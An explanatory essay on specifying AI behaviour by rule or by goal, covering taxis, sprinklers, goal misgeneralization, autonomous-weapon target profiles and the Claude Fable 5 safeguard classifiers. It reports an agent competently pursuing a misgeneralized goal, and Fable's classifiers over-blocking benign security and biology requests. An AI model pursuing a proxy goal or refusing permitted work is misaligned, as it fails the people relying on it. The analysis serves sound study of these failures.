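# Specifying AI Behaviour by Pattern or by Outcome

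## The two forms of specification

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers would like it to do. The task is older than machine learning, and designers have long done it in two ways. A *pattern specification* describes an input and names the action that should follow. Smoke alarms and spam filters work on instructions of this form. An *outcome specification* names a state of the world to bring about, or a score to raise, and leaves the choice of action to the system, as when a route planner receives an address and finds a route to it. Both forms have a *purpose*, which is whatever the designer wanted the specification to achieve and which need not appear anywhere in the system.

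### The automated taxi

The standard illustration is an automated taxi driver. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, works through the design of one and cautions that such a system was still somewhat beyond existing technology. Such taxis are now in use. The robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

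Suppose the car in front brakes and its brake lights come on. Russell and Norvig's *reflex agent* has a condition-action rule: if the car in front is braking, then start braking. Software turns the camera image into the condition "the car in front is braking", which matches the rule and starts the brakes. The *trigger* is the event in which an input matches the pattern and so starts the action.

Instead of such a rule, the *goal-based agent* has the goal of not hitting other cars and a model of how traffic usually behaves. It infers from the brake lights and the model that the car ahead will slow down, and that braking is the only action that avoids a collision. So on a dry road, behind this car, it brakes just as the other taxi does.

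When it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi updates its estimate of how well the brakes work. This changes every behaviour that depends on the estimate, such as how closely it follows, how early it brakes and how fast it enters a bend. Somebody has to find and rewrite every rule in the reflex taxi that assumes a dry road. To go to a new destination, the goal-based taxi needs only the address. The reflex taxi's rules about when to turn and when to go straight work for only one route, so the designer has to replace them all.

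The reflex taxi also has a weakness unrelated to change. On some older cars, it cannot tell from a single video frame whether a red light is a brake light or a tail light, so a taxi that reacts to single frames will either brake continuously for no reason or, worse, never brake at all. Russell and Norvig fix this by having the taxi keep the previous frame, which lets it detect two red lights at the edges of the vehicle coming on together. The taxi still runs on condition-action rules, but its pattern now covers a short sequence of images instead of one. A pattern specification can therefore be quite elaborate, and can draw on the past, without becoming an outcome specification.

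### The same thing in notation

Let *o* be an observation, meaning whatever the sensors have delivered so far. A pattern specification is a set *P* of observations together with an action *a*:

if *o* ∈ *P*, do *a*.

A *rule-based agent* is a system whose behaviour is determined by a list of such pairs. The list needs some way to settle conflicts between rules, and the sample program in a later edition of *Intelligent Agents* uses the simplest, which is to apply the first rule that matches.

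Patterns are sets of observations because the crudest alternative, a table with a separate line for every possible input, would be far too large. The later edition calculates the size of such a table for a taxi with one camera producing 27 megabytes a second. For an hour's driving, the number of lines would have more than 200 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A pattern avoids this by grouping an enormous number of images, such as braking cars of every colour in every light, under one action. This makes the rule usable, but it also means that the designer draws the boundary of *P* without having looked at most of what falls inside it.

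An outcome specification is a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each state *s* of the world. To act on it the system needs a second ingredient, a model that gives the probability Pr(*s* | *o*, *a*) of ending up in state *s* if it takes action *a* after observing *o*. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ Pr(*s* | *o*, *a*) × *U*(*s*), summed over all states *s*.

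For each available action, the agent multiplies the worth of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. A plain goal is the special case in which *U* is 1 wherever the goal holds and 0 everywhere else, so expected utility is the probability of reaching the goal. Russell and Norvig give reasons for wanting more than a plain goal. Many routes reach the passenger's address, but some are quicker or safer than others. Speed and safety also conflict, and a utility function specifies how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

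The pair (*P*, *a*) contains no results, and *U* contains neither observations nor actions, so either the designer or the system has to work out the step from "no collisions" to "brake now". In a pattern specification, the designer does this beforehand and, in Russell and Norvig's phrase, "has precomputed the correct action for various cases". In an outcome specification, the system does it at run time, using whatever model it has by then. This explains most of the contrast between the two taxis. The designer used reasoning about dry brakes to draw *P*, but the finished rule doesn't record that reasoning, so the taxi can't update it when it rains.

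Run-time reasoning also has a weakness, because it is only as good as the model it relies on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an example. The company had designed its driving software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' movements. After that, some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing computed that they were in the bus's way and drove past it. There were no collisions, but Waymo counted 12 citations. Under a flat rule to stay put while the stop arm is out, the faulty prediction would have made no difference. Waymo's correction went some way towards such a rule. Clearing the way for other vehicles no longer takes priority over staying stopped for the bus.

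Real rain has also been harder to handle than textbook rain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo vehicle that detects a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road may slow down but not stop. In April 2026, an empty one drove into standing water in San Antonio at reduced speed (The Next Web, 2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. That November, after its cars had repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of them and temporarily stopped them from using freeways altogether (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

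A Waymo vehicle is not a purely goal-based agent, so this does not refute Russell and Norvig's claim that the goal-based design is more flexible. But the claim needs a condition, because an agent's behaviour adapts to the rain only as well as its model does.

### A warehouse with sprinklers

In a smaller example that allows arithmetic, a warehouse owner wants an automatic fire-suppression system. Under the pattern specification, the system opens the sprinklers when smoke density passes a threshold, so *P* is the set of sensor readings above the threshold and *a* is opening the sprinklers. Under the outcome specification, the system minimises expected fire damage, so *U* is the negative of the damage in dollars. Damage has to include stock ruined by water, because otherwise the system could drench the building at any trace of smoke without lowering *U*.

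Some invented figures show how the two are related. Say an unchecked fire would cost $2,000,000, a fire that meets open sprinklers would cost $200,000, and opening the sprinklers soaks $36,000 worth of goods whether there is a fire or not. Let *p* be the probability of a fire, given the sensor reading. The expected damage is

- sprinklers shut: 2,000,000 × *p*
- sprinklers open: 36,000 + 200,000 × *p*

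The two are equal when *p* = 36,000 / 1,800,000, or 2%. Above that, opening is the better choice. The designer of the pattern version does this calculation once, then looks up the smoke density at which one reading in fifty has turned out to be a fire. The designer writes that density into the controller, but not the $36,000 used to find it.

A year later the owner fills the building with electronics. The stock is worth the same in total, but opening the sprinklers would now ruin $360,000 of it, so the break-even probability rises to 20%. Given an up-to-date inventory, the outcome version adjusts its threshold automatically, while the pattern version keeps opening the sprinklers at 2% until somebody redoes the calculation. The outcome version may also have other options, such as closing fire doors, cutting the power to a forklift charger or sending a guard to look, and it can choose the one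 it expects to result in the least damage. The pattern version can only open the sprinklers or do nothing, but anyone who can read its controller can say exactly when the water will come on. Predicting this for the outcome version would also require its model and inventory.

The smoke sensor with its threshold is a simple *classifier*, a function that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of labels, here "fire" and "no fire". Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a *threshold*, the cut-off above which the label applies. If dust from a sweeping machine opens the sprinklers, that is a *false positive*. If a fire smoulders inside a sealed crate and gives off too little smoke to register, that is a *false negative*. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Both errors are mismatches between the *match set*,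 everything in the world that would satisfy the pattern, and the *intended set*, everything the designer wanted the system to act on.

### What the designer specified and what the system learned

In the examples so far, a person wrote down *P* or *U* and the system followed it. Developers now build most AI systems by *training*. Rudner and Toner describe this as gradually adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that it does better on a mathematical measure of success. When the measure scores a sequence of decisions, it is called *reward*. The reward comes from a *grader*, which may be a formula, a test suite, another learned model or a person. Training produces a *policy*, a function from observations to actions. *Intelligent Agents* also illustrates this with a taxi. Passengers who have had a rough ride leave no tip, the missing tips count against the taxi's score,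 and the taxi can learn to avoid violent manoeuvres without anyone writing a rule about them.

Training complicates the answer to who works out the step from purpose to action, and when. The reward is an outcome specification, but the trained policy may simply map inputs to actions, as a reflex agent does, without weighing outcomes while it runs. In that case, the training process worked out the step before deployment, without the designer. Patterns can also come from training. The designer supplies footage labelled "smoke" and "no smoke" instead of drawing the boundary of *P*, and training finds a boundary that fits the labels.

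A system's behaviour may therefore differ from what its designer specified, and someone has to check one against the other. Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time without anything being broken. The *design specification* is what goes into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does. The design specification is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about, and a poor proxy is a familiar cause of failure.

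AI systems can also go wrong when the design specification is good. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains how. Training selects one function from a very large family according to its score on the training data. Two functions can both score well on that data and still give different outputs for inputs it did not contain. Which one training selects depends on the learning method's built-in biases and partly on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from. The difference stays hidden until there is a *distribution shift*, meaning that the situations a system meets in use differ from those it was trained on.

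The researchers' main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It was rewarded for each correct sphere and penalised for each wrong one. During training, it learned to follow a partner bot that always took the correct order. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, skilfully avoiding obstacles, and kept incurring penalties even though they were among its inputs. The reward was correct, but during training the agent could score just as well by following its partner as by pursuing the correct order itself. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

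Shah and colleagues reserve the term *goal misgeneralization* for the first sort of failure, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Their definition requires only that the behaviour can be described as performing some task well, and does not assume that the network has desires or an internal representation of a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from *goal misspecification*, where the training objective itself fails to capture what the designers want, and notes that a single system can have both problems.

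This problem could arise in either version of the warehouse example. Suppose that in ten years of records every real fire began in the loading bay. A policy trained on those records to keep damage low might learn to protect the loading bay, and a smoke classifier trained on footage from the same records might learn to recognise haze against the loading bay's yellow doors. Each would score as well on the records as the system the owner wanted, and would keep matching it until a fire started somewhere else.

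## What a pattern covers and what its designer meant

The smoke threshold in the warehouse catches dust, which nobody intended, and misses a fire in a sealed crate. The most developed account of this kind of mismatch comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where a pattern specification that triggers an attack is called a *target profile*. Richard Moyes based a proposal for regulation on the term in *Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a weapon system will apply force.

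### Force applied to a "what"

Moyes sorts weapons by what the commander specifies. With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, the commander specifies "where and when". The commander believes the enemy is at a certain place, but the shell works without a description of the enemy, and the thing at that place could be a bridge or a parked lorry. The commander may be wrong and the shell may miss, but a person has still decided where and when to use force.

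A commander who uses a naval mine, a missile-defence gun or certain guided missiles specifies a "what". A sensor takes a measurement *o* of the surroundings, an analysis tests whether it matches the profile (*o* ∈ *P*), and if it does, the weapon applies force (*a*). The analysis can be as simple as the spring in a pressure mine. People decide where the weapon operates and for how long, but within those limits nobody looks at a reading before the weapon acts on it.

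This is useful to militaries because the weapon can hit things whose position the commander doesn't know, react faster than a crew, and keep watch for longer. A warehouse owner prefers an automatic controller to a night watchman with a lever for much the same reasons.

The drawback is uncertainty, which Moyes divided into two kinds in a policy note for Article 36 a few months later. The commander doesn't know exactly where and when the weapon will apply force, and doesn't know what will trigger it. Limiting the area and hours of operation reduces the uncertainty about place and time. What triggers the weapon depends on the profile and on what happens to be nearby.

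### Two mines

The law defines an anti-personnel mine by its purpose, as a mine designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but nothing in the mine itself identifies a person. Moyes describes a common type in which a weight of more than 10 kg compresses a spring and detonates the charge, so its whole profile is "weight greater than 10 kg". An anti-vehicle mine may work the same way, with a threshold of 150 kg and more explosive.

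Suppose that the army laying the mines wants to hit enemy soldiers with the lighter fuze and enemy military vehicles with the heavier one. The match set and the intended set then overlap, which leaves three parts to fill in:

- In both sets, so that the mine works as intended, are a soldier who treads squarely on the 10 kg mine and an army truck that drives over the 150 kg mine.
- In the match set only are all the things that set off the mine although nobody wanted to hit them. For the 10 kg mine these include a farmer, a five-year-old child, a cow and a tractor. For the 150 kg mine they include the tractor again, a school bus and an ambulance.
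- In the intended set only are the targets that get away. A soldier whose boot just catches the edge of the plate may not set off the 10 kg mine, and a dispatch rider on a light motorcycle may pass over the 150 kg mine.

Anything that presses with more than 150 kg also presses with more than 10 kg, so the anti-vehicle mine's match set lies entirely inside the anti-personnel mine's. This has had legal consequences. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, and its negotiators had to deal with anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which can go off when a person disturbs them. In separate talks, diplomats worried about anti-vehicle mines with over-sensitive fuzes. Both kinds of mine were labelled as anti-vehicle, but their profiles came close to covering people. Moyes takes this as evidence that states already treat the profile as something they can regulate.

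Some weapons have target profiles that fit their intended targets much more closely. If a naval weapon recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, few other objects will match. But Moyes holds that a profile "is always only an approximation of intent", and he expects the gap between the two to do more harm the longer a weapon stays active and the more varied the things it encounters.

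### Narrowing the profile

Making the profile stricter trades false positives for false negatives, as with the smoke threshold, because soldiers and civilians overlap in weight. Raising the lighter mine's threshold from 10 kg to 50 kg would spare the child but not the farmer, and the mine would miss more soldiers who tread lightly or off-centre. A threshold of 150 kg would spare the farmer, but it would also spare every soldier on foot, so the mine would no longer be an anti-personnel mine.

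The farmer and the soldier weigh about the same, so no pressure threshold can separate them. Moyes says that when a weapon senses only pressure, the sensor's "language" can describe targets only as pressures. More generally, if two things produce the same reading *o*, no choice of *P* can separate them, because both trigger the action if *o* is in *P* and neither does if it isn't.

Better sensors give designers more features to use in a pattern. Existing weapons use heat shapes, sounds and radar signatures as well as weight. These are all proxies, and they help only where a measurable feature reliably accompanies what the designer has in mind. For an enemy combatant there may be no such feature. A wounded soldier, whom it is unlawful to attack, can weigh as much and give off as much heat as one who is still fighting, and a civilian can dress or behave like either. This is one reason Moyes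 wants a ban on target profiles that represent people. His other reason is a moral objection to reducing people to data points and then killing them on that basis, which better sensors wouldn't address.

A commander can also leave the profile alone and change the surroundings, because a member of the match set can cause an error only if it turns up. One international rule therefore allows certain mines only inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor to keep civilians out. The farmer is still in the match set but is now outside the fence. This works only while the fence stands and the soldiers stay, and in past wars fences have decayed and monitors have had to flee. It also shifts part of the burden onto civilians, who have to keep away.

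Surroundings matter even when the sensor works perfectly. Moyes imagines a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines, which a commander wants to use against armoured vehicles. Suppose the area contains 5 armoured and 15 civilian vehicles, all with their engines running, and the weapon strikes only the first one it finds. If each is equally likely to be found first, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is 75%. The commander can foresee this only if they know that the match set includes civilian engines.

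Ordinary testing may not reveal what a pattern covers beyond its intended targets. If engineers test the heat sensor only on armoured vehicles, they learn how often it misses them, but not whether it also responds to buses. Moyes considers it improper to tell a commander, after such a test, that the weapon targets only armoured vehicles. To find the limits of a match set, testers have to think of things the designer never meant to hit and test those too. Machine learning makes this harder because the features a learned profile responds to may be unrelated to what people consider similar.

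### "Unless" clauses

Another way to narrow a pattern is to add exceptions. Moyes gives the general form as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z". The usual proposal is a weapon that attacks vehicles but does not attack if it detects an ambulance. In terms of observations, the weapon attacks when *o* ∈ *X* and *o* ∉ *Y*, where *X* is the heat shape of a vehicle and *Y* is a medical emblem.

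This can separate things that *X* alone cannot. But *Y* is also a pattern, with its own match set and intended set, and its errors have the opposite effects to those of *X*. If something that isn't an ambulance matches *Y*, the weapon spares a lawful target. If mud covers an ambulance's markings, or the ambulance is a borrowed van that never had any, *Y* fails to match and the weapon attacks. The designer also has to set a boundary for "proximity". To predict what the weapon will do, a commander must now understand every pattern and how they combine.

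Moyes's more basic objection is that a profile with exceptions reverses the legal default. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person or object is civilian. Under such a profile, everything in *X* is a target except the few protected things that somebody thought to list and a sensor can recognise, so civilians are safe only if they resemble an entry on the list. An enemy can also imitate an entry on purpose, which is a problem for any pattern that protects an emblem. Moyes also worries that commanders would trust the exceptions and use the weapon where they would otherwise have held back, so a feature meant to protect civilians could lead to more attacks near them.

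He accepts some exceptions, such as one that would stop a ship's missile-defence gun from firing whenever an aircraft's radar signature is about to cross its line of fire. Only a few kinds of protected object are found around a ship, and they show up on radar in predictable ways, so people can check the exception properly. As a general safeguard, he suggests that operators estimate the expected harm to civilians as if the exceptions didn't work. An exception could then prevent harm, but operators couldn't use it to justify an attack.

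The warehouse owner could add a clause of this kind by having the controller open the sprinklers when the reading is above the threshold, unless the sweeping machine is running. That would end the false alarms from dust, but it would also leave the building unprotected if the sweeping machine's battery caught fire.

### Judging the category and judging the thing

Somebody has to take responsibility for each strike, and lawyers disagree about how much of the judging a person can do before switching the weapon on. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A military objective is roughly something that contributes to the enemy's military action and whose destruction brings a definite advantage.

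Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides this duty into four tasks in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirms that the object it is about to strike is the one it classified. Sari calls this last task individuation.

A commander can decide in advance whether a whole category of objects counts as a military objective, as mobile rocket launchers do by their nature. But nobody can tell whether a particular object belongs to that category until the weapon has found it. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's short version of the argument, uses the example of telling a rocket launcher from an ice-cream van. Sari concludes that when a weapon finds its own targets, its commander cannot have finished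 verifying them by the time it is activated. Conventional forces already split the work in a similar way. Under NATO doctrine, a headquarters validates a target from its file, perhaps weeks before the strike, and the crew must still positively identify it just before they fire.

Sari uses two weapons to show how much judging is left to the machine. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, flies to a set area and circles there, searching for radar emissions. It compares each one with a library of hostile air-defence signatures, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided beforehand that such radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and fixed how close a match must be. Sari considers the weapon's share of the judging modest because it identifies its target by the hostile emission, which is the feature that defines the category.

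Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that learns what a type of target looks like and then compares its camera's view with what it has learned. In standard use, the operator still assigns a particular target to each bomb. Sari considers an army sending such a weapon to search an area for targets in unknown positions, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. The weapon would have to classify each object by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, choose among several matches, and keep track of the chosen object until impact. The machine would then do more of the verification, and its reliability would depend on how well the learned features matched the legal category. If the weapon could also adjust those features by itself, Sari adds, it would be hard to say whether it was applying a person's classification or making a new one.

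Sari leaves mines out of this analysis because a mine stays in place until something presses on it, while a Harpy searches for its target. Moyes counts both as the same broad kind of weapon. The difference between a mine and a Harpy may affect which treaty applies, but both act when a sensor reading meets a stored condition, and for both one can ask what else would meet that condition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also counts mines as autonomous weapons, takes the opposite view of timing. According to the March 2026 version of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and this determination "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since nobody intervenes after activation, the attack begins at activation, and the user must finish judging it by then. The user must be satisfied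 that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, and must allow for foreseeable changes. In effect, the user has to judge every case in the match set that could arise in that area and time.

The ICRC accepts that this is possible only under tight limits. Some things are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars, and they stay that way between activation and strike. A profile for a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship. Other things are military only because of how someone is currently using them. A profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over would also match the trucks of fleeing civilians, and a requisitioned truck becomes civilian again when the soldiers return it. People are harder still to classify, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender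 may look much like one about to shoulder it to a sensor. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians.

Sari makes three objections. First, the ICRC lets machines do technical tasks but reserves legal ones for people, and he thinks the duty to verify doesn't divide that way, because a weapon that matches a reading to a required level of confidence is already gathering and assessing the information the law requires. Second, he argues that verification concerns a specific object, and there isn't one yet at activation. Third, he says the ICRC's position conflicts with its own demand that attackers keep checking their information up to the launch of an attack and, where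 feasible, during it. If the attack starts at activation, only the machine is left to do the checking. He adds that the ICRC's principle, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not maintain.

Sari supports the last objection partly by citing the ICRC's rejection of classifying objects in advance. The citation is weaker support than it seems, because the ICRC makes a partial exception for objects that are military by nature, the only targets it would allow.

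The force of the objection that there is nothing yet to classify depends on how well anyone can know what will match the pattern. If a commander knows that only hostile radars can trigger the weapon in a given area and period, then every possible strike is on a hostile radar, and the commander has judged them all before seeing any. A commander might be able to know this for a Harpy over open sea. It is much harder with learned visual features, because nobody can list everything that might match them, and in that case Sari is right that judgement at activation is incomplete.

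But the machine's confirmation helps little in the same cases. If an ice-cream van matches the launcher profile, checking the van against the profile will wrongly confirm that it is a launcher. Repeating the check may catch a momentary sensor fault, but showing that the profile's boundary is in the wrong place takes evidence from outside the pattern. In the warehouse, a second reading from the smoke sensor won't distinguish thick dust from smoke, but a heat sensor might.

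Some obligations remain after a weapon is activated, including weighing the expected harm to civilians around the target. Sari considers three ways to meet them. The weapon could hand the decision back to a person, which slows it down. It could do the weighing itself, but he says it is widely agreed that current systems can't. Or it could break off whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk. This last option is a very broad "unless" clause, and it needs a pattern that reliably identifies such risks. Sari expects that it would also severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

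The legal news service Jurist reported that a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The conference instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal form is still undecided, according to the report.

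## Automation triggered by a classifier

An engineer chooses the 10 kg threshold of a mine's fuze. In many newer systems, training on examples determines what counts as a match instead, and a match still triggers the action before anyone has looked at it.

Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, uses classifiers as safeguards. These smaller AI systems check each conversation for signs of misuse. At launch, according to Anthropic, they looked for requests related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. When a classifier detected such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered in Fable's place and the user saw a notice. Separately, Fable can decline a request itself.

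### From a written category to an action

Designers of such a system start by writing down what it should catch. For cybersecurity, Anthropic published four classes of request:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or tampering with logs. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences) and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. The classifiers should block these too.
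- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems. Many of these get through, but the classifiers block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and secure coding, which the classifiers should let through.

Some of these distinctions depend on facts that the text of a request may not contain. Anthropic says a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A security consultant and a criminal can type the same sentence, so a classifier that receives only the sentence can't distinguish them, just as the mine's fuze can't distinguish the farmer from the soldier. Anthropic chose to block both until it had better ways to recognise trusted users. It now runs verification programmes that loosen safeguards for vetted professionals, so whether a request is blocked depends, in effect, on who sent it as well as what it says.

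Another entry covers vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. If a competitor releases a better model, this category can shrink even when users send the same requests.

The next step is to turn the written category into labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Anthropic system that protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a list of rules about what to block and what to allow. A classifier trained this way never applies the rules directly, so whether it blocks a case unlike any of the examples depends on where the learned boundary happens to lie.

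Training then produces a function that scores each input, and the form of the labels can distort those scores. Cunningham and colleagues label each exchange as a whole, but their classifier has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful later. Standard training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, because half of the exchanges that begin this way are labelled harmful. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the points in an exchange where the score is highest. Training then barely penalises a low score on the opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless one. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one odd word could not stop an answer.

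Finally, the designer picks a threshold and attaches an action to it. Training the classifier doesn't determine either choice. The right threshold depends on how rare true cases are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the warehouse has a trained smoke detector that catches 99% of fires and gives a false alarm in 1% of fire-free hours. Fire is present in 1 hour in 10,000. Over a million hours, the results would be:

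| | Fire | No fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, just under 1%, are real. The detector is right in 99% of all hours, but nearly all of those are quiet hours in which it correctly raised no alarm.

The share of hours with a fire, here 0.01%, is the *base rate*. If the same detector were in a fireworks store with a fire in 1 hour in 100, half its alarms would be real. In the warehouse, catching every fire would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because there are so few fires. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%.

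Base rates also affect how to read a trained score. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, since a detector has little to learn from one fire in 10,000 examples. A score of 50% then means that a reading is equally typical of fires and of fire-free hours. In the warehouse, only one such reading in 10,000 comes from a fire. Developers therefore have to convert the score into a probability that holds where the detector will be used before they can compare it with a threshold based on costs.

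### When to act on a doubtful alarm

It might seem that nobody should open the sprinklers on an alarm that is 99% likely to be false. That depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability of a fire given the alarm. Let *C*_fp be the cost of a false positive, meaning the loss from opening the sprinklers for nothing. Let *C*_fn be the cost of a false negative, meaning the extra loss from leaving them shut during a fire. Opening the sprinklers is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and leaving them shut is a mistake with probability *p*. Opening is therefore better when

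(1 − *p*) × *C*_fp < *p* × *C*_fn,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_fp / (*C*_fp + *C*_fn).

In the warehouse's original figures, a needless soaking cost $36,000 and leaving the sprinklers shut during a fire cost an extra $1,764,000, so this rule gives the same 2% threshold as before. An alarm that is real 1% of the time is below that threshold, so the sprinklers should stay shut.

Suppose the owner switches to stock that is worth more but tolerates water better, so that *C*_fp is $20,000 and *C*_fn is $4,000,000. The threshold drops to 20,000 / 4,020,000, or about 0.5%, and the same alarm should now open the sprinklers. On average, opening them on an alarm costs about $19,800 in needless damage, while ignoring the alarm costs about $39,200.

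Outcomes enter a pattern specification through the choice of threshold. The trained part of the detector estimates the probability of a fire, and the threshold sets how high that probability must be for the controller to act. To choose the threshold well, the designer has to consider what happens afterwards, using the same losses that would go into a utility function. But the controller stores only the resulting threshold of 0.5%.

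The rule also accounts only for the losses that the designer includes, and treats each as fixed. At these rates the warehouse would have about 88 false alarms a year. Under the rule, opening the sprinklers every time is still the better choice, but an owner would probably disconnect the system within a few months, and it would then no longer respond to fires.

### The safety margin on Fable 5

Anthropic made a similar calculation for Fable 5 but did not publish any costs. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the *safety margin*, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

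According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It judged that a single missed request could be catastrophic, whereas a false positive meant that a weaker model answered the query. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it is not a false-positive rate, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief treated it as one. The same practitioner reported far more triggers on legitimate security work, often set off by routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a catalogued software flaw. Both reports can be true. If one session in 25 were security work and only those sessions triggered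 a classifier, the overall figure would be at most 4%, even if every one of them did.

An IBM security researcher quoted by SC Media said that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Another found that it rejected requests for secure code, although Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also check everything the model reads besides the user's message, including web search results, files, stored memories and content from connected services. A user who asks for a summary of a folder can therefore trigger a switch because of one document they have never opened. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, after which the same text may trigger the classifier again.

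The cyber margin widened further within weeks. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the miss did the public little harm, though the company lost nearly three weeks of access to its newest model. A developer's estimate of *C*_fn is likely to include such losses as well as harm to outsiders.

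The margin also depends on whether users can see the safeguard act. At launch, one of Fable's safeguards, aimed at people using it to develop other frontier language models, acted without telling the user. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that this had been the wrong trade-off. It made the safeguard visible and warned that false positives might rise. Hiding the action makes a narrow boundary easier to keep, but people who are wrongly flagged can't report it, so a claim of few false positives is hard to check.

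### Fewer alarms, for different reasons

A classifier that better separates harmless from harmful requests can cut false positives without missing more harmful ones, which raising the threshold can't do. Anthropic aimed for this when it updated the biology safeguards in August 2026. Staff began with the written category, rewriting the constitution to describe benign uses in detail and asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content.

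In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

If the mix of requests stayed the same and the new classifier missed nothing important, at least 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch involved questions that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. Most alarms were false by that standard, as in the warehouse, and Anthropic had decided to act on them anyway. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 85% as a fall in triggers on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which doesn't show what share of all alarms was false. Neither announcement says how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so the size of the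 improvement in accuracy is unknown.

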